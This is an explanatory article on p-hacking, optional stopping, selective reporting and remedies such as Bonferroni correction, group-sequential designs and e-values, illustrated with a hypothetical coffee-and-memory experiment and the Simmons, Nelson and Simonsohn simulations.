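# P-hacking and selective reporting in science and in AI safety evaluations

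## What a significance test promises

P-hacking means running several analyses of the same data, or choosing among possible ones, and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. Selective reporting means publishing the outcomes or whole studies that came out well and leaving out the rest. Both practices add false findings to the scientific literature, even when no one makes up data. Psychologists began to worry seriously about them around 2011, but they affect every field that relies on statistical tests. A similar problem can arise when AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities and decide which results to publish.

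A significance test guarantees less than many of its users think, and the guarantee holds only under a condition that is easy to break.

### One experiment, one test

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether coffee helps people remember words. She randomly assigns 40 students to two groups of 20, gives one group coffee and the other decaf, and counts how many words from a list each student recalls. The coffee group recalls two more words on average. But students differ in memory (say the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is three words), so two groups of 20 would rarely have equal averages even if coffee did nothing. She needs to know whether a two-word gap is more than luck would usually produce.

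The test starts from the null hypothesis, which is usually that there is no effect. Here, it is that coffee makes no difference to average recall. Assuming this is true, the psychologist calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as hers, in either direction. This probability is the p-value, and for her numbers it is about 0.04. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation already assumes that it is. This misreading is so common that the American Statistical Association warned against it in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice.

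Researchers call a p-value significant when it is at or below a threshold called the significance level, or alpha, which is usually 0.05. In the standard decision procedure, as Lakens explains in the textbook chapter *Using p-values to test a hypothesis*, it matters only whether the p-value falls below the threshold, not by how much. The researcher then tentatively acts as if there were an effect or as if there were none. Nothing in mathematics singles out 0.05. Wasserstein and Lazar repeat a statistician's complaint that colleges teach it because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught it to them. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that alpha is part of the study's design, so researchers have to choose it before the data arrive and keep it fixed afterwards.

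A test can also miss a real effect. Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons report in *P-Curve* that with 20 people per group, power is 79% if the true effect is 0.9 standard deviations and 46% if it is 0.6. In the coffee experiment those effects would be 2.7 and 1.8 words, so if coffee really adds 1.8 words, the psychologist is a little more likely to miss the effect than to find it. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) note in *False-Positive Citations* that groups of 20 are too small to detect, in a representative sample, that men are heavier than women. When power is low, a researcher who believes in an effect and gets p = 0.12 can reasonably suspect that the study missed it, and so be tempted to look at the data again.

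Suppose that coffee does nothing, and that the psychologist chose her test before she saw any data. Then every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, or, in statisticians' terms, p-values are uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis. To see why, imagine 10,000 repetitions of the experiment, ranked from the most extreme gap to the least. Each repetition's p-value is its rank divided by 10,000, so number 500 has p = 0.05 and number 5,000 has p = 0.5. A new experiment is equally likely to land at any rank, so p is at or below 0.05 in 5% of experiments and at or below 0.04 in 4%, which leaves 1% between the two.

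The rule fails for small samples with yes/no outcomes, because only a few p-values are possible. *Distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis for discrete data* (2025), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, covers this case. For example, if a fair coin is tossed ten times, nine or more tosses on the same side give p = 0.02 and eight give p = 0.11, with no possible values in between. The test therefore comes out significant about 2% of the time instead of 5%.

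The false positive rate is how often a procedure reports an effect when there is none. For measurements on a continuous scale, it equals alpha exactly as long as the test's assumptions hold. Because this rate covers only experiments with no effect, an alpha of 5% does not mean that 5% of significant findings are false. That share also depends on power and on how many of the tested hypotheses were true.

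The promise also applies only to a single test chosen in advance. Greenland and colleagues note that every p-value rests on the assumption, along with others such as random assignment, that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. A very small p-value may therefore mean that coffee works, or that somebody picked it out because it was small.

### Several tests on the same data

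How much the picking matters is a short calculation. If there is no effect, one test has a probability of 1 − alpha of correctly finding nothing. If k tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, the probability that all of them find nothing is (1 − alpha) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

1 − (1 − alpha)^k

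With alpha at 0.05 and no real effects, two independent tests have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one false positive, nearly double the 5% chance for a single test. With fourteen tests, a false positive is more likely than not.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Bonferroni threshold for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.0167 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 |
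| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 |

When an experiment varies two things at once, such as coffee and sleep, the standard analysis usually runs three tests, one for the effect of coffee, one for the effect of sleep, and one for whether the effect of either depends on the other. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* (2016) puts the chance of at least one false positive at 14% if the three tests are independent, and adds that many psychologists do not realise this.

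Most tests on the same data are not independent. Suppose the psychologist measures recall straight after the list and again ten minutes later. Students who did well the first time will mostly do well the second, so if the coffee group happened to get the better memories, both tests will tend to show it. The average number of false positives per experiment is still two times 5%, but they are concentrated in fewer experiments, so the chance of at least one rises by less than it would with independent tests. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, explain that a second measure adds nothing if it correlates perfectly with the first, and produces the full inflation given by the formula if the two are uncorrelated. In simulations by Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), reported in *Big little lies*, choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes produced roughly 40% false positives,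 and correlated outcomes produced fewer. Larger samples did not lower the false-positive rate.

The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each one. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so ten tests at 0.005 have at most a 0.05 chance of producing any false positives, whether or not the tests are correlated. The correction also reduces power. In the coffee experiment, a threshold of 0.005 would cut the chance of detecting a 2.7-word effect from 79% to a little under half, and when the tests are strongly correlated, much of that loss is unnecessary.

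The Bonferroni correction also requires knowing how many tests were run, because it divides the significance threshold by that number. A researcher who planned ten tests knows the number, but one who kept trying analyses until something worked usually doesn't, and a reader who sees only the published test cannot. Simmons and colleagues rejected Bonferroni as a solution to flexible analysis because nobody can tell which choices, or how many, contributed to a given finding, and because without a fixed rule, researchers could be flexible about the adjustment too.

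### Six terms that people mix up

*Researcher degrees of freedom* are the defensible choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that the researcher did not fix beforehand. For example, a researcher may have to decide whether to include a student who dozed off, whether a misspelled word counts as recalled, and whether to adjust for how much coffee each student normally drinks. Every study has such choices, and having them is not misconduct.

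*P-hacking* means using those choices on one dataset to turn a non-significant result into a significant one, knowingly or not. The psychologist gets p = 0.12, drops the student who dozed off, gets p = 0.04, and writes up the second analysis.

*HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means changing the hypothesis to fit the results. Suppose a study finds that coffee made no difference to recall overall, but that the women who drank it recalled more. The researchers then write the paper's introduction as if they had predicted that coffee helps women's memory. Stefan and Schönbrodt contrast this with p-hacking, which bends the data to fit the hypothesis.

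*Selective reporting* means leaving an outcome, an analysis or a study out of what is made public because of how it turned out. P-hacking nearly always involves some selective reporting, but a researcher can also report selectively without p-hacking, for example by running five studies with one planned analysis each and submitting only the one that worked.

*Publication bias* is a property of a literature, not of an individual researcher. It occurs when studies' results affect whether they are published, so the published studies differ systematically from all the studies researchers completed. Editors and reviewers contribute by favoring significant results, and authors contribute by never submitting nonsignificant ones.

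*Fraud* is making up or falsifying data. It is distinct from p-hacking in principle, but Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who confessed in 2011 to years of fabrication, did both. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) quotes the university committees that investigated him. The committees also found problems in studies he had not fabricated. In one experiment with a six-item questionnaire, the dataset included only four of the items; in another with the same questionnaire, two different items were missing. Neither omission was mentioned. Selecting items this way is p-hacking, even though the answers were real.

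The labels overlap most when a study has several outcome measures. Say the psychologist recorded recall, recognition, reaction time and mood, and only one of the four came out significant. If it was recognition, and she reports it as evidence for her original idea that coffee helps memory, most people would call that p-hacking. If it was mood, and the paper presents itself as a study of coffee and mood, it looks more like HARKing. Stefan and Schönbrodt base the choice of label on how different the measures are in meaning, and they leave the final decision to the reader. The choice matters little, because four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive whichever label is used.

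### Where the idea came from

In 1956, long before the term "p-hacking" existed, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published an article on the difference between research that tests a hypothesis and research that looks for one. It was translated into English as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (2014). De Groot argued that researchers who explore data find chance patterns as well as real ones, and that if the exploration shapes how they process the data, they cannot interpret the significance tests exactly. He wanted researchers to register their hypotheses and test procedures in advance, but almost no one took this up. Zwaan (2014), who accepted the translation as editor of the journal *Acta Psychologica*, reports in *Back to the Future* that, by the translators' count, others had cited the original twice by then.

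Others rediscovered the problem and gave it names such as "fiddling", "data snooping" and "significance chasing", without much effect on practice. A bad couple of years changed things in psychology. A leading journal published nine experiments that appeared to show people responding to future events, Stapel confessed, and Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn published their 2011 paper, which introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom". The three had been reading new articles in their weekly journal clubs and no longer believed them. Their best guess was that researchers were running many analyses on the same data and reporting the significant ones, rather than committing fraud. They soon called this p-hacking. The word is in the title of a conference talk they gave in January 2013 and in the abstract of the P-curve paper, which Simonsohn and colleagues posted as a working paper that April.

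### Why good faith is no protection

The name "p-hacking" is unfortunate because it suggests that researchers do it knowingly. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues attributed it to two factors, neither of them dishonest: it is often unclear which choice is best, and the researcher wants a significant result. People are good at interpreting ambiguous information in their own favour and finding reasons that convince them. A researcher with two defensible options, only one of which gives a significant result, will tend to conclude that it was the right choice.

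This ambiguity is easy to underestimate. Simmons and colleagues looked through roughly 30 articles in *Psychological Science* to see how researchers who measure reaction times discard implausible responses. Some threw out the fastest 2.5%, others everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. For slow responses, the cut-offs ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and there were also several percentage and standard-deviation rules. That makes six rules for "too fast" and twelve for "too slow", or 72 defensible ways to clean one dataset. The resulting tests would be strongly correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive would be well below that for 72 independent tests, but still above 5%.

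The false positive rate depends on which analyses a researcher would have accepted, however sincere the researcher is. Looking back in 2018, Simmons and colleagues wrote that they knew many researchers, themselves included, who readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. Everyone thought this was wrong in the way that jaywalking is wrong. Simmons and colleagues decided that bank robbery was the better comparison after they ran simulations in which four common choices together raised the false positive rate from 5% to 61%.

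## Deciding when to stop collecting data

One of the four choices behind that 61% was when to stop collecting data. Suppose the psychologist has tested 20 students per group and gets p = 0.12. She recruits ten more per group, tests all 60 together and gets p = 0.04. She would have stopped after the first test if it had been significant, so she gave herself two chances at a false positive. This can seem harmless because she dropped nobody, kept the same analysis and added participants, which is normally a good thing. Testing as the data come in and stopping once the result is significant is called optional stopping. Many researchers told Simmons and colleagues that they thought it had only a trivial effect on the false positive rate.

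### Why a second look adds false positives

If coffee does nothing, about 50 of 1,000 such experiments will still give a significant result with 20 students per group, and those researchers stop and write up their results. The other 950 researchers add ten students per group and test again. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, 7.7% of experiments ended with a significant result. That is 77 of the 1,000, so the second test added about 27. It added fewer than 50 because two-thirds of its data were already in the first test.

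If all 1,000 researchers had waited and tested only at 30 per group, about 50 would have found a significant result. Roughly 27 of the 50 who found one early would have seen their p-values rise back above 0.05, and 27 others would have seen theirs fall below it. With optional stopping, both sets count as significant, because a researcher who stops at a significant result doesn't collect the data that would have reversed it.

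Testing more often during data collection raises the false positive rate. A researcher who first tests at 10 observations per group, and again after every added observation per group up to 50, gets a false positive 22.1% of the time. Starting at 20 lowers this to 16.3%, and also testing only after every ten additions lowers it to 11.5%. Stefan and Schönbrodt found the same pattern over a wider range, with the rate rising with more frequent tests, a smaller starting sample and a larger maximum sample.

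Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reports that experimenters are surprised when he scolds them for testing their data as they accumulate. Yet he also relays an argument that a researcher who just misses significance may recalculate the required sample size, collect the extra data and test again without any adjustment. This procedure still tests the data twice, and near misses are the results most likely to reach significance on a second test.

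### From five looks to infinitely many

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*, calculated the false positive rate when researchers test their data at equally spaced points during collection, using a threshold of p ≤ 0.05 each time. The middle column below gives their figures for normally distributed data, as reproduced by Ludbrook and in Lakens's textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. The last column gives the rates from the formula for independent tests.

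| Looks | False positive rate | If the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |

The false positive rate climbs slowly because each look adds a smaller share of new data, but it approaches 100% as the looks continue. For example, a researcher might check the results after 10 students, then 100, then 1,000, multiplying the sample by ten each time. Nine-tenths of the data are new at each look, so each is almost a fresh test, with a false positive chance not far from 5%. If the researcher keeps going indefinitely, one of these tests will eventually give a false positive. That might take an extremely large sample, and even after 1,000 equally spaced looks, nearly half of experiments with no real effect still have no significant result.

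### Planning the looks

As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues propose that researchers fix the stopping rule before collecting data and report it. The rule can be arbitrary, such as "as many people as we can get before the end of the semester", because the end of the semester does not depend on the results.

But researchers can have good reasons to look at their data early. If a drug works, patients in the control group should get it as soon as possible, and if it does harm, the trial should end. Lakens argues that psychologists have a similar duty not to waste participants' time. Group-sequential designs allow early looks. Researchers plan a fixed number of looks and use a stricter threshold at each, so the overall false positive rate stays at 5%.

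Suppose the psychologist plans to look at the data five times, once after every 40 students. The course text *Sequential methods and trial protocols* includes two well-known sets of thresholds, both named after the statisticians who proposed them.

| Look | Students so far | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
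| 3 | 120 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

Suppose her p-values at the first four looks are 0.23, 0.036, 0.012 and 0.007. Without correction, she would stop at the second look. She would stop at the third under Pocock's rule and at the fourth under O'Brien and Fleming's.

DeMets and Lan (1994) explain in *Interim Analysis* where the thresholds come from. A single planned test requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. Pocock's rule requires 2.41 at every one of the five looks, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k, which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Statisticians find the constants 2.41 and 2.04 by assuming there is no effect, adding up the chances of first crossing the threshold at each look, and adjusting the constant until the total is 5%. Bonferroni would also work, but its p-value threshold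 of 0.01 per look is stricter than necessary because the looks share data.

These designs have a larger maximum sample size than a single planned test. According to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, detecting an effect of half a standard deviation (1.5 words) with 90% power requires 168 participants for one planned test and at most 200 for five looks under Pocock's rule. O'Brien and Fleming's rule adds little to the maximum because its last threshold is close to 0.05. The average matters more than the maximum, since many studies stop early. With three looks, if the effect is as large as planned for, the average sample is 72% of the single-test sample under Pocock's rule and 80% under O'Brien and Fleming's. If there is no effect, the averages are 114% and 101%.

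Under Pocock's rule, a final p-value of 0.03 is not significant, although it would have been if only one test had been planned. Many clinicians find that hard to accept.

Early stopping also exaggerates effects, even when the error rate is under control, because a study is most likely to stop when chance has inflated its estimate. The same text simulates trials with ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The average estimate was 0.53 in trials that reached significance and 0.23 in the rest. Lakens notes that a meta-analysis, which pools studies and gives larger ones more weight, averages out the error. This works only if the studies that ran to the end without a significant result are also available.

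### Looks that nobody planned

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial randomised 3,837 patients to the drug propranolol or a placebo and used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for seven planned looks at the data. At the sixth, the difference in deaths was 2.82 standard errors, above the threshold of 2.23, and after long discussion the monitoring board stopped the trial almost a year early. According to DeMets and Lan, critics pointed out that the board had met according to the calendar, although the thresholds assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. They also asked what would have happened if the board had wanted an extra meeting.

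Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets developed in response, treats the 5% as a budget. The researchers choose in advance a function that says how much of it they may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. One version, which approximates Pocock's rule, is

0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

The Pocock spending function sets the total chance of a false positive permitted by each point in data collection, which is 0 at the start, 0.031 halfway and 0.05 at the end. The O'Brien–Fleming version permits only about 0.003 by halfway. At each look, software calculates the p-value threshold that brings the total up to the permitted amount. In one of Lakens's examples, the first look happens after 76 of 198 planned participants instead of 66. The threshold for that look rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253, and the threshold for the second look falls from 0.0217 to 0.0204.

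Researchers can therefore change the number and timing of the looks, but not in response to the results. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that deliberately abusing a badly chosen spending function can double the error rate, though the increase is small with the common functions. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) says that American and European drug regulators have endorsed planned alpha spending in guidance that first appeared in 1998.

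Alpha spending does not allow open-ended studies. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) points out that it requires a maximum sample size set in advance. If a trial reaches that size with a promising but non-significant result, it has already used its full allowed false-positive rate, and extending it breaks the guarantee that the rate stays within that limit.

### E-values

Anytime-valid methods remove that limit by letting a researcher look at the data after every observation, stop for any reason and carry on later, with no planned end. Most of these methods use e-values. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) defines an e-value as a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers multiply the e-values from successive batches of data and reject the null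 hypothesis if the running product reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 when alpha is 0.05.

Suppose the psychologist tests students in pairs, one with coffee and one with decaf, and records who recalls more words, ignoring ties. If coffee does nothing, the coffee drinker wins half the time. She compares this with the possibility that the coffee drinker wins 70% of the time. Each win multiplies her running product by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each loss by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If coffee does nothing, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the product does not grow on average.

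Suppose she stops as soon as the product reaches 20. Under the null hypothesis, the product's average when she stops is still at most 1. If more than 5% of experiments reached 20, those experiments alone would raise the average above 1, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. So at most 5% can reach 20, however long she continues. This is Ville's inequality. She can also change the 70% as she learns more, as long as she chooses each pair's figure before seeing its result.

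The e-value procedure has less power than an ordinary test with a fixed sample size. If coffee wins 14 of 17 pairs, the product is 24 and she can reject the null hypothesis. With 13 wins, the product is only about 10, which is too low to reject it, whereas an ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 17 pairs would give p = 0.025. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated a two-group study with 100 looks at the data and no real effect. Unadjusted testing gave 37.6% false positives, while the paper's e-value procedure gave 2.2%, less than half the 5% it allows.

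Brannath and Fischer explain that a test uses its whole allowance for false positives only if the product always finishes at exactly 0 or exactly 20. A study that ends at 6 has not reached 20, but another team can keep multiplying from 6, whereas a product of 0 would stay at 0. How much power is lost for this flexibility depends on the test and on how early studies stop. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) finds that for comparing proportions in two groups, the option to stop early makes an e-value test competitive in power with the standard fixed-sample test.

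### Does the stopping rule matter to the evidence?

Many Bayesian statisticians, who use data to update the probabilities of hypotheses, think the plan for when to stop does not affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose the psychologist has tested 12 pairs, and coffee won nine and lost three. If she had planned to test 12 pairs, the chance of nine or more wins would be 0.073 if coffee has no effect. If she had planned to continue until coffee lost three times, the chance of needing 12 or more pairs would be 0.033 under the same assumption. The students and their scores are identical, but only the second plan gives a significant result.

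A Bayesian would compare how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Nine wins and three losses are about 4.5 times (1.4⁹ × 0.6³) as probable if coffee wins 70% of the time as if it wins half the time. The stopping plan changes how many orders of wins and losses are possible, but that number multiplies both probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) applies the same reasoning to optional stopping, which makes barely significant data more likely under both hypotheses but doesn't change the ratio of the two probabilities. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought this principle scandalously wrong when he first heard it in 1952 but ten years later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

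Frequentists reply that a test should control how often researchers go wrong, which depends on what they would have done had the data come out differently. *Sequential Medical Trials* (Anscombe, 1963), a review of Armitage's book of the same name, describes control of error probabilities as Armitage's primary requirement. Bayesian methods do not automatically provide this control. With a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible beforehand, a 95% Bayesian interval for normal data with a known spread is the same as the ordinary confidence interval. If the true effect is zero, a researcher who stops once the interval excludes zero will be misled as often as the 1969 table shows. A Bayesian can answer that a flat prior gives no weight to an effect of exactly zero, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously should use a different prior.

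Both sides are right, but about different questions. The Bayesian claim is about how strongly the data in hand favour one hypothesis over another, given the model and the prior, while the frequentist claim is about how often a procedure misleads over many uses. The Bayes factor, the ratio just calculated, can sometimes be used for both. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that rejecting a fully specified null hypothesis when the Bayes factor reaches 1/alpha keeps the false positive rate at or below alpha under any stopping rule. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the rate to 5%, but a threshold of 3 limits it only to 33%.

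The psychologist was still wrong to add ten students per group and report p = 0.04, because a p-value is a claim about error rates, and optional stopping raises the false positive rate. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* accepts optional stopping, even when undisclosed, if researchers use Bayes factors, but calls it cheating if they use p-values.

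## Choosing outcomes, groups, controls and exclusions

Alongside their simulations, Simmons and colleagues reported an experiment with an impossible result. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or "Kalimba", an instrumental, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the average age was 20.1 years in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other group (p = 0.040). Because the songs were assigned at random, the usual conclusion would be that listening to the Beatles had made students nearly a year and a half younger.

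The data were real and the report met the journal standards of the time, but it left a lot out. Simmons and colleagues reprinted it later in the paper with the missing facts added. The study had 34 students, not 20, because a third group had listened to "Hot Potato", a children's song by the Wiggles. The researchers had checked for significance after roughly every ten students, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked each student for a dozen things, including how old they felt, their mother's age, their political orientation, the square root of 100 and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award. Without the adjustment for father's age, the groups' average ages were 20.3 and 21.2, and p was 0.33.

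Adjusting for father's age is reasonable. Students with older fathers tend to be older themselves, so the adjustment removes part of the spread in students' ages and makes a difference between groups easier to detect. Here it cut the standard error of the gap from about 0.9 years to 0.6. It also widened the gap from 0.9 years to 1.4, because the two groups' fathers happened to differ in age. But the researchers could equally have adjusted for mother's age, gender or political orientation, and readers of the first version could not have known that. The researchers could also have switched the outcome to how old students felt. In an earlier experiment, they had found that "Hot Potato" made students feel older (p = 0.033). In this one, students felt older rather than younger after the Beatles song, but the difference was not significant, so the first version did not mention it.

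### How four choices reach 61%

Simmons and colleagues estimated the effect of such choices by simulating 15,000 experiments for each scenario, with 20 people per group and no real effect. They counted an experiment as a false positive if at least one of the analyses was significant.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at p < 0.05 | At p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes | 9.5% | 2.2% |
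| Add ten people per group and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Drop one of three groups, or keep all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| The first two | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The first three | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, as might be found between recall straight after the list and recall ten minutes later. The psychologist can test either outcome or their average. The average gives her an extra chance because two effects in the same direction that each fall just short of significance can be significant when averaged. If each outcome has p = 0.07, their average has p of about 0.04.

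The simulation randomly labelled each participant male or female, so gender represents any characteristic unrelated to the outcome. The researcher compares the two groups, then repeats the comparison with an adjustment for gender, then tests whether the effect differs between men and women. The last test causes most of the increase in false positives. Whether coffee helps people on average and whether it helps women more than men are nearly independent questions, so testing both gives a false positive rate close to the 9.75% for two independent tests. The adjusted comparisons add the other two percentage points.

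With three groups, such as no coffee, one cup and two cups, the researcher can compare any pair or test for a steady rise across all three. Four independent tests would produce at least one false positive 19% of the time. The actual rate is lower because each pair shares a group with the other pairs, and the test for a steady rise is nearly the same as comparing no coffee with two cups.

None of these figures looks alarming alone, but a researcher who can combine all four choices gets a false positive 61% of the time. Each figure includes the 5% false-positive rate of the original test. Trying the four choices one at a time on the same experiment would add at most 4.5, 2.7, 6.7 and 7.6 percentage points to that rate, for a total of at most 26.5%. The rest comes from combining choices, such as testing delayed recall in the larger sample, adjusted for gender, with the one-cup group left out.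 Three outcomes, two sample sizes, four p-values involving gender and four ways of comparing the groups make 96 possible p-values. These are heavily correlated, but together they are as likely to produce at least one false positive as about 18 independent tests.

Simmons and colleagues thought even 61% might be too low, since researchers often have more than two outcomes and more than one possible control, and can exclude participants or decide afterwards that the early data were only a pilot.

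### Outliers, subgroups and other choices

Stefan and Schönbrodt collected twelve p-hacking strategies from the literature and simulated each one on data with no effect. Four resemble those above: choosing among outcomes, choosing among experimental groups, optional stopping, and adding control variables. The table gives the rates they report for choosing outcomes and six other strategies.

| Strategy | What the researcher tries | False positive rate |
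|---|---|---|
| Choosing outcomes | Ten uncorrelated measures | About 40% |
| Excluding outliers | Twelve methods of identifying them | Almost 30% |
| Transforming variables | Logarithm, square root and reciprocal | Over 25% |
| Analysing subgroups | Everyone, then each half of one two-way split | Just above 10% |
| Making categories | Splitting a continuous measure into halves or thirds | About 10% |
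| Switching tests | Seven tests of the same difference | About 7.5% |
| Rounding down | Treating p-values up to 0.051, or up to 0.06, as 0.05 | 5.1% or 6% |

The order of the strategies is little guide to which is worst, because each false-positive rate depends on how far the researcher goes. Trying three methods of identifying outliers, for example, gave a rate of 15% instead of almost 30%. Each method also allows several tests. If the psychologist relates coffee intake to recall, she can exclude people with unusual intake, unusual recall, or both, and she can move the cut-off each time. The rate also depends on the shape of the data. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite simulations in which choosing among cut-offs of 2, 2.5 and 3 standard deviations produced up to 45% false positives, mostly when the data were skewed.

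Researchers often justify a transformation by saying that their data did not follow a bell curve. Stefan and Schönbrodt also simulated researchers who transformed the variables only if a formal check found that the data did not follow one, and the false positive rate fell substantially. Transforming the variables could then produce a false positive only if the check wrongly rejected the bell curve and the transformation happened to make the result significant.

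For three of the strategies, Stefan and Schönbrodt describe what raises or lowers the false positive rate but don't give a single figure. One of these strategies is to change which questions count towards a score. The psychologist might measure alertness with ten questions, and SPSS, a popular statistics program, can calculate how consistent the answers would be without each one. She drops the worst question and tests again. She can also test the dropped question alone, arguing that it must have measured something else. False positives increase steeply as she drops more questions, especially if the answers are only weakly correlated. In one simulation they cite, trying different versions of the scales for two predictors in five regression models produced a false positive rate of 97%.

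Adding a control variable has a strong effect on the result only if the control correlates with the outcome, as father's age does with a student's age, so an unrelated control gives the researcher few new chances to get a significant result. Researchers can also choose among many methods of filling in missing data with plausible values. Many of these methods base the values on trends in the rest of the data, which can make a weak trend look stronger. The danger is greater when 20% of values are missing than when 5% are, and at 5% it hardly matters how many methods the researcher tries.

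Rounding p-values down adds the fewest false positives and is the easiest to catch, since anyone can recalculate a p-value from the published test statistic. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite a study of psychology articles from 1965 to 2005 in which 36 of 93 p-values reported as exactly 0.05 were actually larger.

Most of these differences come from how many tests the researcher runs and how much the data change from one test to the next. Seven tests on the same numbers raise the rate only to 7.5%, because they nearly always give the same result. Three tests, on everyone, then men, then women, raise it to more than 10%, because the men and the women are different people. Swapping one experimental group for another raises the rate less than swapping the outcome, because the control group's data stay the same, while a new outcome replaces all the measurements.

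Stefan and Schönbrodt also simulated a researcher who tries several strategies in turn. She fills in missing data in five ways, then tries transformations, then drops questions from a scale, and finally excludes outliers using three methods. Excluding outliers would have raised the false-positive rate by ten percentage points on its own, but as the last step it added only 3.5. In the Simmons simulations, by contrast, combining choices raised the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. The results probably differ because this researcher gives up on one strategy before starting the next, whereas reaching the 61% rate in the Simmons simulations requires mixing them.

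Stopping at the first significant result gives the same false positive rate as running every analysis and reporting the smallest p-value, because the rate depends on which analyses the researcher would have accepted.

### Why larger samples rarely help

Larger samples do little to prevent the false positives that come from choosing among outcomes. Journals have asked for them as part of their response to false positives. But if coffee has no effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive with either 30 or 300 people per group, and adding people does not make two outcomes more strongly correlated. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, sample size mattered little for choosing among outcomes or subgroups. Larger samples helped slightly with control variables and a little with transformations, where going from 30 people to 300 lowered the false-positive rate by about five percentage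 points.

A larger sample does limit how impressive a false positive can look. With 20 students per group, coffee has to appear to add about 1.9 words to reach significance, but with 300 per group half a word is enough. A reader who checks the effect size may then decide it is too small to matter. Larger samples also reduce the temptation to p-hack when an effect is real, because the planned test will usually find it. When there is no effect, the incentive is less clear. A researcher may be more willing to publish a null result from a large study, or more determined to find a significant result in data that were so expensive to collect.

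A stricter significance threshold works better, but Stefan and Schönbrodt found that lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the highest false positive rates by less than the factor of ten expected without p-hacking.

### Does anyone combine all four?

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks the 61% figure has misled people. In *False False Positive Psychology*, a post on his blog Replication Index, he points out that no single choice in the Simmons table raises the false-positive rate above 12.6%. Reaching 61% requires combining all four, and he regards doing so in every study as hard to distinguish from fraud. He argues that if false positives take that much effort, they are not easy to produce, and the simulations are no reason to think that most published findings are false.

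He also asks how Simmons and colleagues got significant results in both of their song experiments. At 61% per experiment, the chance of two in a row is about 37%. He simulated a design based on the second experiment, with three groups, two outcomes, ten control variables and repeated testing up to about 200 people per group, and got a significant result 77% of the time. But the real experiment stopped at 34 students, and he estimates the chance of a significant result at that stage as about 40%, or 16% for two in a row. He concludes that Simmons and colleagues were lucky, did more p-hacking than they described, or did not report unsuccessful experiments.

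The 61% describes one procedure applied only to false hypotheses, whereas real researchers also study effects that exist, so Schimmack is right that it does not estimate how many findings are false. He used the distribution of published p-values to estimate that 15% of findings in social psychology are false, with an interval from 10% to 47%. He is also right that p-hacking does not always succeed. Even with all four choices, 39% of the simulated experiments produced no significant result, and real experiments that end this way are likely to stay unpublished.

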